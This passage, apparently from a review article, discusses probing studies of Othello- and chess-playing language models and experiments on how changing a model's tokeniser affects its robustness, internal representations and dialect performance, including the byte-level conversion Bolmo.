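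They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks got only 1.7% wrong in the best layer, compared with more than 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a linear form.

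To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers adjusted its hidden states until the probe reported a different colour for one square. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method also worked on positions that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59). These positions never occur in the training data, so the model can't have memorised their legal moves.

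### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table shows each probe's accuracy in its best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy (%) |
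|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Small neural network | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

A little algebra explains why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour c, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × t

| Player to move | Disc | t | m | c |
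|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | Yours | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| White | Mine | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them. If the hidden state stores the two values in separate directions, the black cases lie at opposite corners of a square and the white cases at the other two, so no straight line separates them. The probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about half the board on average. If it guesses the colour of each disc, it will score about 75%, which is what the black-and-white probe scored. The small neural network did better because it could compute the product.

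Relative labels suit the task because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains, legality depends only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. A model that uses these labels can apply the same rules on every turn. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. When they added the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the hidden states, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board, with 0.10 errors per position.

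The list of moves contains neither set of labels. Li and colleagues probed for black and white pieces, the natural labels for someone looking at a board, but the model had organised the same information differently. Their choice of labels made the representation appear nonlinear, so a failed linear probe may only mean that the experimenter tested for the wrong variable.

High accuracy can mislead too, because a probe can get many squares right from who played where, without tracking which discs were later flipped to the other colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a board without flips as a baseline and measures how much of its error a probe removes. For example, if the baseline got 80% of squares right and a probe got 98%, the probe would have removed 18 of the 20 percentage points of error, or 90%. For Othello-GPT, the linear probe with relative labels removed 92%, so the model does keep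 track of the flips.

### One game in several notations

Because token IDs are arbitrary, a separate model trained on the same games with all the squares renamed would learn the same things. It is less obvious whether a single model trained on two notations would represent the board separately for each or use one representation for both.

In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained models on Othello games written in two notations, each of which was one of three kinds. An atomic notation uses one token per move, a split notation uses one to three, and a compositional notation writes the row and column separately. They trained a probe on games in one notation and tested it on games in the other. They also varied the number of anchor tokens, which stand for the same move in both notations. The table shows the share of squares the probe got right.

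| Pair of notations | No anchors (%) | 1 anchor (%) | 2 anchors (%) | 4 anchors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic and atomic | 53 | 82 | 97 | 97 |
| Atomic and split | 47 | 47 | 73 | 97 |
| Atomic and compositional | 51 | 59 | 67 | 97 |

Without shared moves as anchors, a probe trained on one notation was almost useless on the other, even when the notations differed only in the names of the squares. Four shared moves were enough to align the two boards almost perfectly. In an aligned model, a probe trained on one notation could also be used to change the moves the model predicted in the other, with 0.20 errors per position, compared with 2.75 in an unaligned model.

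Probes could do poorly without anchors even if the model organises the two boards in the same way, because it could store them in different directions, where a probe from the other notation wouldn't find them. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tested this by training a model on ordinary games and on games with scrambled tokens, then comparing the vectors that linear probes had learned for the state of each square. The average cosine similarity between the two notations was 0.03, no better than chance. Rotating one set of vectors to fit the other raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled vectors. A rotation preserves the angles between vectors, so the squares are related to one another in nearly the same way in both notations.

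A second test used the whole hidden state. Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation for all the layers, gave the model a game in ordinary notation, and rotated its hidden states at one layer. The model then predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled notation almost perfectly, except when the rotation was applied at the last layer, where accuracy fell as the games got longer. This is strong evidence that the later layers can process both boards in the same way, although the researchers trained each model only once. The scrambled notation also kept one token per move, so the test doesn't cover differences in segmentation.

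A model that represents the board in the same way for two notations may still not be able to apply what it learns in one to the other. When Hua and colleagues gave models with aligned board representations further training in one notation, their play in the other didn't improve. It did improve if the models read two notations but always wrote their predictions in a third. Perhaps the further training mainly changed how the models turned a board into output tokens, so it helped with both input notations only when they shared an output notation.

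### Chess, one character at a time

Standard chess notation leaves out more than Othello's. "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3, but a reader has to know the position to tell where the knight came from. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two models on 16 million games from the website Lichess, written in this notation. Each token was one of 32 characters. The 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, all had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

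Karvonen used linear probes to predict which of 13 states each square was in: empty, or occupied by one of either player's six kinds of piece. The probes were right on 99.6% of squares for the 16-layer model and about 75% for an untrained one. They do fairly well on the untrained model because many squares are predictable, such as those that are usually empty.

He then picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece from the hidden states, leaving the text unchanged. Judged against a board without that piece, 41% of the original model's moves were legal, compared with 92% of the altered model's. The intervention also blurred the positions of some other pieces, so the probe's vectors don't isolate one piece perfectly. Still, a model that reads a move in several fragments can evidently compute the board position and use it to choose moves.

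### Adding the names of the pieces

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) varied the notation, starting from UCI, which was designed for chess programs and gives only a move's starting and ending squares. A bishop's move from f1 to b5 is "f1b5", which the model receives as two tokens. A second version added the piece's letter to 15% or 25% of moves during training but left it out of the games used for testing. In a third, every move had the letter in both training and testing.

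The models received 1,000 unfinished games, each with the starting square of the next move, and predicted the ending square. The test was whether that square was legal. The last three columns count the main types of error.

| Training games | Piece names | Legal (%) | Impossible for that piece | Path blocked | King left in check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | None | 74.0 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
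| 15,000 | Some | 88.4 | 20 | 58 | 38 |
| 15,000 | All | 87.0 | 1 | 99 | 29 |
| 50,000 | None | 92.9 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 50,000 | Some | 94.9 | 3 | 30 | 18 |
| 50,000 | All | 94.7 | 0 | 36 | 17 |
| 200,000 | None | 97.7 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 200,000 | Some | 97.0 | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| 200,000 | All | 98.2 | 0 | 13 | 5 |

With 15,000 training games, including some piece names in them raised accuracy by 14.4 percentage points, even though the test games had none. With 200,000 games, the names no longer raised accuracy. They therefore helped the model learn to track pieces from less data, but it could learn to do so without them.

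Almost all of the gain came from information about the type of piece on the starting square. Moves through blocked paths did not become rarer, and with 15,000 games they became more common. Part of that increase is probably a side effect, because a bishop wrongly moved like a knight cannot also be blocked by a pawn on that move. But checking a path also requires the locations of other pieces, and the piece names helped much less with that.

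Large language models are already exposed to chess notation in pretraining. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that when such models are trained further on chess, their performance differs between standard notation and UCI, and suggests that standard notation is far more common in pretraining data. The experiment measured only performance, and familiarity with a notation could produce this difference even if the model represents the position equally well in both.

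### A board or a collection of rules?

Accurate probes and successful interventions don't establish whether these models have a single coherent representation of the board. If a probe is right on 99.6% of squares and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only 77% of the time. Attempts in 2024 to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT also found evidence that it computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, much like the heuristics language models use for arithmetic.

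However, a model can use local rules and still represent the board. Once a rule has marked D5 as "mine", later layers can use that result regardless of how the model reached it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to look for such rules, and describes the model as first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves.

Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. When few squares are left, a simpler rule may often be enough to find the legal moves. But changing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its moves in late positions, with 0.112 errors per position, so the model seems to use both the board and a simpler rule.

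*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests whether a model's predictions are coherent. If two lists of moves lead to the same position, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, at least one continuation should differ. A model trained on random taxi routes scored 100% on one of these measures when the test covered only the next step, but 50% when it covered longer continuations.

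The Othello-GPT trained on random games passed these tests, and it kept making legal moves when the experimenters replaced some of its choices with other legal ones. A version that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games failed both tests. A nonlinear probe could still read about 90% of squares from that model, so a fairly accurate probe does not guarantee coherent play.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that when models learn new tasks that depend on the board, they tend to treat different positions alike if the same moves are legal in both. This suggests that a model often recovers only enough of the board to find the next legal moves, as the minimal computation hypothesis for arithmetic would predict. But this result concerns what a model carries over to new tasks, and the model may still represent details of the board that it ignores in those tasks.

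The championship model may also have failed because it had only about 110,000 games to learn from. Karvonen suspected this, and his success with 16 million human chess games supports the idea, though he changed the game as well as the amount of data. Training Othello-GPT on 110,000 random games would show how much of the failure comes from dataset size and how much from the way experts play.

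## What changes when only the tokeniser is changed?

The scrambled Othello notation renamed every square but kept one token per move. Changing a language model's tokeniser keeps the symbols the same and changes only how they are grouped into tokens. Researchers can either train matched models with different tokenisers or give an already trained model new input and output layers.

### Fourteen models from one recipe

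Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models as similar as possible apart from their tokenisers. Each has about one billion parameters outside its embeddings and trained for 100,000 steps of about a million tokens each. English made up 40% of the corpus, and Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi shared the rest equally. The models' random starting values also matched. The researchers pooled all fourteen vocabularies, drew one random vector for each string, and gave each model the vectors for its own tokens, so a token such as "the" starts with the same embedding in every model that has it.

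The tokenisers came from existing models, so they differ in several ways at once, including vocabulary size, the text used to build the vocabulary and how they handle digits. ByT5 works with bytes and has 259 tokens, while the largest vocabularies have about 256,000. TokenMonster, built from English text alone, checks the text ahead before making each split.

To test the models, the researchers wrote 40 easy questions, such as one about the capital of France, and had native speakers translate them into the other four languages. They added smaller sets on arithmetic and science. The native speakers then altered the questions in ways that real users might. They typed Turkish on an English keyboard, which turns "ş" into "s", wrote Chinese in Latin letters, misplaced spaces and left out accents. Other versions used the typesetting language LaTeX or decorative characters, such as circled letters.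 The score is the share of its accuracy that a model loses:

drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a drop of 25%. The table shows ten of the fourteen tokenisers.

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Text read in training (GB) | Average drop (%) | Drop on decorative characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
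| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 216 | 17 | 51 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 100 | 22 | 53 |
| Comma | 64,000 | 279 | 22 | 61 |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | 438 | 22 | 57 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 477 | 22 | 11 |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 264 | 25 | 53 |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | 452 | 26 | 59 |
| Qwen-3 | 151,646 | 411 | 26 | 57 |
| Gemma-2 | 256,128 | 471 | 26 | 57 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 437 | 27 | 54 |

XGLM's tokeniser converts decorative characters to ordinary ones before it splits the text, so its model often receives the same tokens for both. This explains one difference in the table. Without the decorative-character column, the XGLM and Gemma-2 models both have an average drop of 23%.

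A misplaced space can greatly change the tokens. If the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count") is mistyped as "güns ayısı", the Llama-3.2 tokeniser splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", which have little to do with either original word. ByT5's tokeniser returns nearly the same bytes, with only the space moved. The model using ByT5's tokeniser had one of the smallest performance drops on errors of this kind outside English (18%, compared with an average of 21%).

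### Is TokenMonster really the most robust?

Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that TokenMonster did best because it is consistent. For example, many tokenisers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, while TokenMonster treats them alike.

But TokenMonster's model was also worse at the original questions. It answered 88% of the English ones correctly, while the Gemma-2 model answered 98%. Across the seven question sets, the two models averaged about 76% and 86%. A 17% drop from 76% leaves 63%, and a 26% drop from 86% leaves 64%. This calculation is rough because the average drop weights the languages differently, but it suggests that the two models did about equally well on altered text, and that TokenMonster's model dropped less because it started from a lower score.

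The problem is clearer in another experiment by the same researchers, which applied an algorithm that computes byte probabilities from a trained token-based model without retraining it. Gemma-2's drop shrank from 26% to 17%, matching TokenMonster's. However, its accuracy on the original questions fell from 86% to 65%, so it probably answered fewer altered questions correctly than before.

Chance differences between training runs also affect the results. When the researchers trained the Llama-3.2 version from three random starting points, the average drops were 24%, 26% and 27%. All the tokenisers except TokenMonster lie between 22% and 27%, so repeating the experiment could change most of their ranking. The researchers report that most of the differences they discuss are statistically significant, but their main comparison has only one training run per tokeniser.

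They conclude that the tokeniser's design affects robustness more than the size of the model or the amount of training. With the Llama-3.2 tokeniser, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had drops of 26%, 26% and 22%, so size alone made little difference. The evidence on training goes against this conclusion. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B use two of the same tokenisers but were trained for far longer, and their drops were only 11% and 13%. They also did well on the original questions. Those models differ from the fourteen in size and data too, but they show that a model can become much more robust without a new tokeniser.

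### Equal tokens, unequal text

All fourteen models were trained on the same number of tokens, but the amount of text per token depends on the tokeniser. ByT5's tokeniser uses 7.7 tokens for an average Farsi word, while XGLM's uses 1.4. As a result, the model with ByT5's tokeniser was trained on only 100 GB of text, and the one with Gemma-2's was trained on 471 GB. Any difference between these two models could come from how their tokenisers split text or from how much text they were trained on.

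Giving every model the same text would create a different imbalance, because a model with short tokens would train for many more steps. Altıntaş and colleagues consider this the worse problem, but they trained four models that way as a check. These models were trained on the same text as the Llama-3.2 version, which came to 100 billion to 170 billion tokens, depending on the tokeniser.

| Tokeniser | Tokens for the same text (billions) | Drop with equal tokens (%) | Drop with equal text (%) |
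|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 100 | 26 | 24 |
| Llama-3.2 | 105 | 26 | 23 |
| Qwen-3 | 115 | 26 | 25 |
| Comma | 170 | 22 | 24 |

They take these results to confirm that the tokeniser determines robustness. The figures could equally mean that these four tokenisers hardly differ. Comma led by four points when the models processed equal numbers of tokens, but had no lead when they read equal amounts of text. The Llama-3.2 model's drop changed by three points, even though its training was almost the same both times. The check also leaves out ByT5 and TokenMonster, which read the least text and would have been the most useful to test.

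### Turning a finished model into a byte-level one

Training matched models from scratch shows how a tokeniser affects learning, whereas replacing a finished model's tokeniser tests how closely the trained network is tied to the tokens it learned from. Minixhofer and colleagues replaced the tokeniser of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and called the result Bolmo.

Reading single bytes would slow down an ordinary transformer, because a text has more than four times as many bytes as tokens. Bolmo therefore groups bytes into patches. The original transformer forms the core of the new model and works on one vector per patch.

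1. Each byte receives an embedding. The model adds to it the old embedding of the longest old token that ends at that byte.
2. A small recurrent network, the local encoder, passes information along the bytes.
3. A boundary predictor decides after each byte whether the patch ends there.
4. The vector at the last byte of each patch goes into the core.
5. The model adds the core's output for the latest complete patch to the vectors of the bytes that follow, and a second recurrent network, the local decoder, predicts the next byte. It chooses from 512 symbols, because each of the 256 bytes comes in one version that ends a patch and one that doesn't.

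The boundary predictor compares neighbouring bytes. If a is a transformed version of the current byte's vector and b a transformed version of the next one's, then

boundary score = ½ × (1 − cos(a, b))

The score is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The predictor looks one byte ahead because ordinary tokenisers also use later text. For example, a tokeniser would typically cut after "Hello Wor" if the next character is "!", but not if the word continues as "World". Bolmo can't look ahead when it generates text, so it relies on the 512 symbols instead.

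The conversion has two stages. In the first, Minixhofer and colleagues froze the core and trained only the new parts, on 9.8 billion tokens of text. The boundary predictor learned to place cuts where the old tokeniser had placed them. The encoder learned to produce patch vectors that gave the same result as the old embeddings after the first four layers of the core. The decoder learned to match the old model's probability for each token by multiplying the probabilities of its bytes. If the old model gave "cat" a probability of 0.2, the new one could match it by giving 0.4 to "c", 0.625 to "a" and 0.8 to a "t" that ends the patch.

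In the second stage, they trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens, which they say is under 1% of a typical pretraining budget. They also trained Olmo 3 itself on the same data for the same number of tokens, to separate the effect of using bytes from the effect of more training.

| Tests | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 after more training | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 56.0 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
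| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Generative question answering | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |

Bolmo scores within two points of its source model, Olmo 3, on general questions but does worse at mathematics. Most of that loss also appears in the copy of Olmo 3 that had more training, so the switch to bytes is not the main cause.

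The same copy also gains 15 of the 19 points by which Bolmo beats Olmo 3 on the character tests, without any change of tokeniser. This gain evidently comes from the 75 million tokens of exercises in spelling and editing words in the training data. Three other byte-level models of similar size scored between 47.3 and 49.3 on these tests, below even the original Olmo 3. So reading bytes doesn't by itself make a model good at such tasks, though Bolmo did learn more than the Olmo 3 copy from the same exercises.

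Which model does better on code depends on how many attempts each gets. On HumanEval, Bolmo's first attempt worked 40.6% of the time, compared with 49.0% for Olmo 3. With sixteen attempts, Bolmo solved 74.7% of the problems and Olmo 3 solved 71.1%. Bolmo's programs seem to be more varied, but Minixhofer and colleagues caution that they tried only one set of sampling settings.

### How much of the old tokeniser is left?

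Bolmo's results suggest that a transformer can keep most of what it has learned after its original input and output layers are removed. That would mean the middle layers don't depend on the particular vectors stored in those layers. But the conversion preserves much of the old tokeniser, so the change may barely affect the middle layers.

Bolmo preserves the old embeddings almost intact. A patch usually ends where an old token ended, and the longest old token ending at that byte is then usually the same token. The vector that Bolmo sends to the core therefore starts out with the old embedding in it. Minixhofer and colleagues say they kept these embeddings for efficiency, and that a larger local encoder can generally perform as well without them. Even with that larger encoder, the first stage would train it to approximate the old embeddings. In tests on a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, the patch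 vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the embeddings they replaced.

The boundaries matter just as much. The researchers converted OLMo 2 1B in several ways and measured each converted model's average score on nine tests after the first stage, while the core was still frozen. They tested each one with the old tokeniser's exact boundaries and then with the boundaries the model predicted. The original model scored 59.3.

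| What the model predicts | Looks ahead | Bytes judged correctly (%) | Score with exact cuts | Score with predicted cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a token | One byte | 99.2 | 57.9 | 55.6 |
| End of a token | No | 96.0 | 58.0 | 42.5 |
| Start of the next token | No | 99.2 | 55.7 | 53.4 |

When the cuts are exact, the frozen core works nearly as well as before. This is good evidence that a small network can compute suitable input vectors from bytes, so the core doesn't need a table with one entry per token. When 4% of bytes are judged wrongly, roughly one mistake for every six tokens, the score falls by 15.5 points.

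The core's dependence on the cuts probably explains only part of this fall. The encoder learned to produce patch vectors only at the correct cuts, so a wrong cut may give the core a vector unlike any it received in training. By contrast, an ordinary tokeniser that cuts a word in an unusual way still supplies embeddings that were used in training. In Ghosh and Jyothi's experiments, larger models lost a smaller share of their accuracy than this, even when every word was cut at random.

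The second stage allows the core to adapt, and it gives better evidence of flexibility. In some runs, Minixhofer and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained everything at once, using extra tokens to make the total compute comparable. The model's predictions were slightly worse, but the gap shrank as training continued and was smaller for larger models. The transformer can therefore connect to new input and output layers without a separate imitation stage. However, these runs still trained the boundary predictor to reproduce the old tokeniser's boundaries.

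They also trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter model with longer patches, which reduce the number of steps through the core. Performance declined smoothly as the patches grew. They made the longer patches by removing some of the old token boundaries, so each patch was still a series of whole old tokens. Merging the most frequent pairs worked better than merging the pairs that were easiest to predict. They suggest that this is because frequent merges create the fewest distinct new units and so stay closest to what the original model learned. If that is right, the core still benefits from familiar groupings after its embeddings have been removed. Patches that end in the middle of old tokens would be a harder test of whether the transformer can learn to work with very different units.

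The most striking evidence that the core survives comes from a calculation on the parameters. The Allen Institute had also made a version of Olmo 3 that follows instructions. Minixhofer and colleagues took the change in the core's parameters that this training had caused, and added it to Bolmo:

new core = Bolmo's core + (instruction-trained Olmo 3's core − original Olmo 3's core)

Without further training, Bolmo's score on a test of following instructions rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, compared with 66.9% for the instruction-trained Olmo 3. If the second stage had rebuilt the core in a new form, adding a change designed for the old form would probably have produced nonsense, so whatever the model uses to follow instructions must have stayed largely in place. However, the method doesn't work for every model, and it benefits from Bolmo's close imitation of the old tokens.

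### When the model chooses the cuts

Bolmo copies its cuts from a tokeniser, so it can't show which units a network would learn on its own. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2026) compares two kinds of model that learn where to cut text while learning to predict it. It uses very small versions of both, with 2 to 3 million parameters, trained in 18 languages.

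A subword segmental language model (SSLM) considers every possible segmentation of a text and adds up their probabilities:

P(text) = sum of P(segmentation) over all segmentations

Training raises the probability of the text, which favours segmentations into predictable tokens. An H-Net instead predicts boundaries between bytes and groups the bytes into patches, much as Bolmo does, but it doesn't learn those boundaries by copying a tokeniser.

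To see whether the learned units match the meaningful parts of words, the researchers compared the cuts with linguists' analyses. The correct analysis of "reaping" is "reap" and "ing", with one cut. A model that returns "re", "ap" and "ing" finds that cut and adds a wrong one, so half of its cuts are right and it misses none. Its F1 score is therefore

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

The English SSLM split "reaping" into "rea" and "ping" at step 2,200, but split it correctly by step 2,950. SSLMs for other languages had average scores from about 0.26 in Telugu to 0.65 in Hindi, generally higher than byte-pair encoding. H-Nets scored below 0.1 in every language.

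Better prediction doesn't always lead to more meaningful units. The Tamil SSLM split one word correctly by step 450 but later switched to a wrong split, presumably because it made the text easier to predict. *What Tokens are Learned* describes this as a trade-off in languages that build words from many parts.

The contrast between SSLMs and H-Nets comes partly from their design. The researchers limited the SSLMs' tokens to five characters and gave them a list of 10,000 frequent words, while an H-Net can join several words into one patch. Short units are more likely to end where a meaningful part of a word ends. Still, both kinds of model could have learned the usual subword units, and the H-Nets in particular learned very different ones. Vemula and Krishnamurthy also report that small BERT models performed competitively on language tasks with the SSLMs' segmentations, so a model can do without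 the usual vocabulary. These experiments don't show whether the choice of units changes what the later layers compute.

### Dialects spelled out in characters

People who write in a dialect also give a model unfamiliar tokens. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) gives the example of "building", which can be a single token, while "buildin'" may take three. Language models are less accurate on reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English than on the same problems in Standard American English, and the tokeniser is an obvious possible cause.

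Elle tested whether the way text is split into tokens at the time of reading causes the difference in accuracy between two versions of a problem, one of them in dialect. The nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, of 1 to 12 billion parameters, had been trained on ordinary tokens but received both versions as single characters. If the splitting were the cause, the difference should have shrunk, but it grew in five models and shrank in four. With either way of splitting the text, the models were less certain of the next token on the dialect version in 93% of the pairs.

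A probe reading the hidden state just before the answer could also still tell the dialects apart when the text was split into characters. Its accuracy ranged from 86.4% in the smallest Gemma model to 99.6% in the largest Llama, compared with at least 99% with ordinary tokens. This is not very surprising, because the two versions contain different words and spellings however the text is split. A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

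Elle concludes that the disadvantage extends beyond the tokeniser to the model's learned parameters. The accuracy results support this, though nine models can't rule out a modest effect of the cuts. But the tokeniser may have helped to shape those parameters. During training, a model may process "building" as one token many thousands of times, and "buildin'" much more rarely and in pieces. Splitting both words into characters after training doesn't undo this, particularly if the model's early layers reassemble the familiar words.

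To separate the effect of a spelling's rarity from the effect of how the tokeniser splits it, researchers need models trained from the start with different tokenisers. The fourteen TokSuite models would suit this. If rare spellings put the model with the byte-level ByT5 tokeniser at as large a disadvantage as the others, the training text would be a more likely cause than the tokeniser.

### The missing comparison of circuits

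None of these experiments shows whether models with different tokenisers use the same circuits. No study seems to have directly compared circuits across models that differ only in their tokeniser, so the evidence is limited to accuracy and a few studies of representations.

Altıntaş and colleagues cite one such study, in which Thao Anh Dang and colleagues (2025) compared mT5 and ByT5. Altıntaş and colleagues describe the two models as sharing an architecture and training data. ByT5 needed more layers to encode information about the forms of words. This makes sense if a byte-level model has to assemble words before it can analyse them, and it suggests that changing the tokeniser can move a computation to a different depth. It doesn't show whether the computation is otherwise the same.

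Arithmetic would be a good place to look, because some of the matched models use up to three digits per token and others use one. Researchers could trace a sum through both kinds of model and check whether the attention heads and MLP neurons split the computation in the same way. The models are small, but they answer most of the benchmark's simple arithmetic questions correctly.

Bolmo and Olmo 3 allow a more direct test, because their cores started from the same parameters and Bolmo's patches mostly end where Olmo 3's tokens do. Copying Olmo 3's activations into Bolmo at the end of the same word, one layer at a time (activation patching), would show where the two models' computations match.
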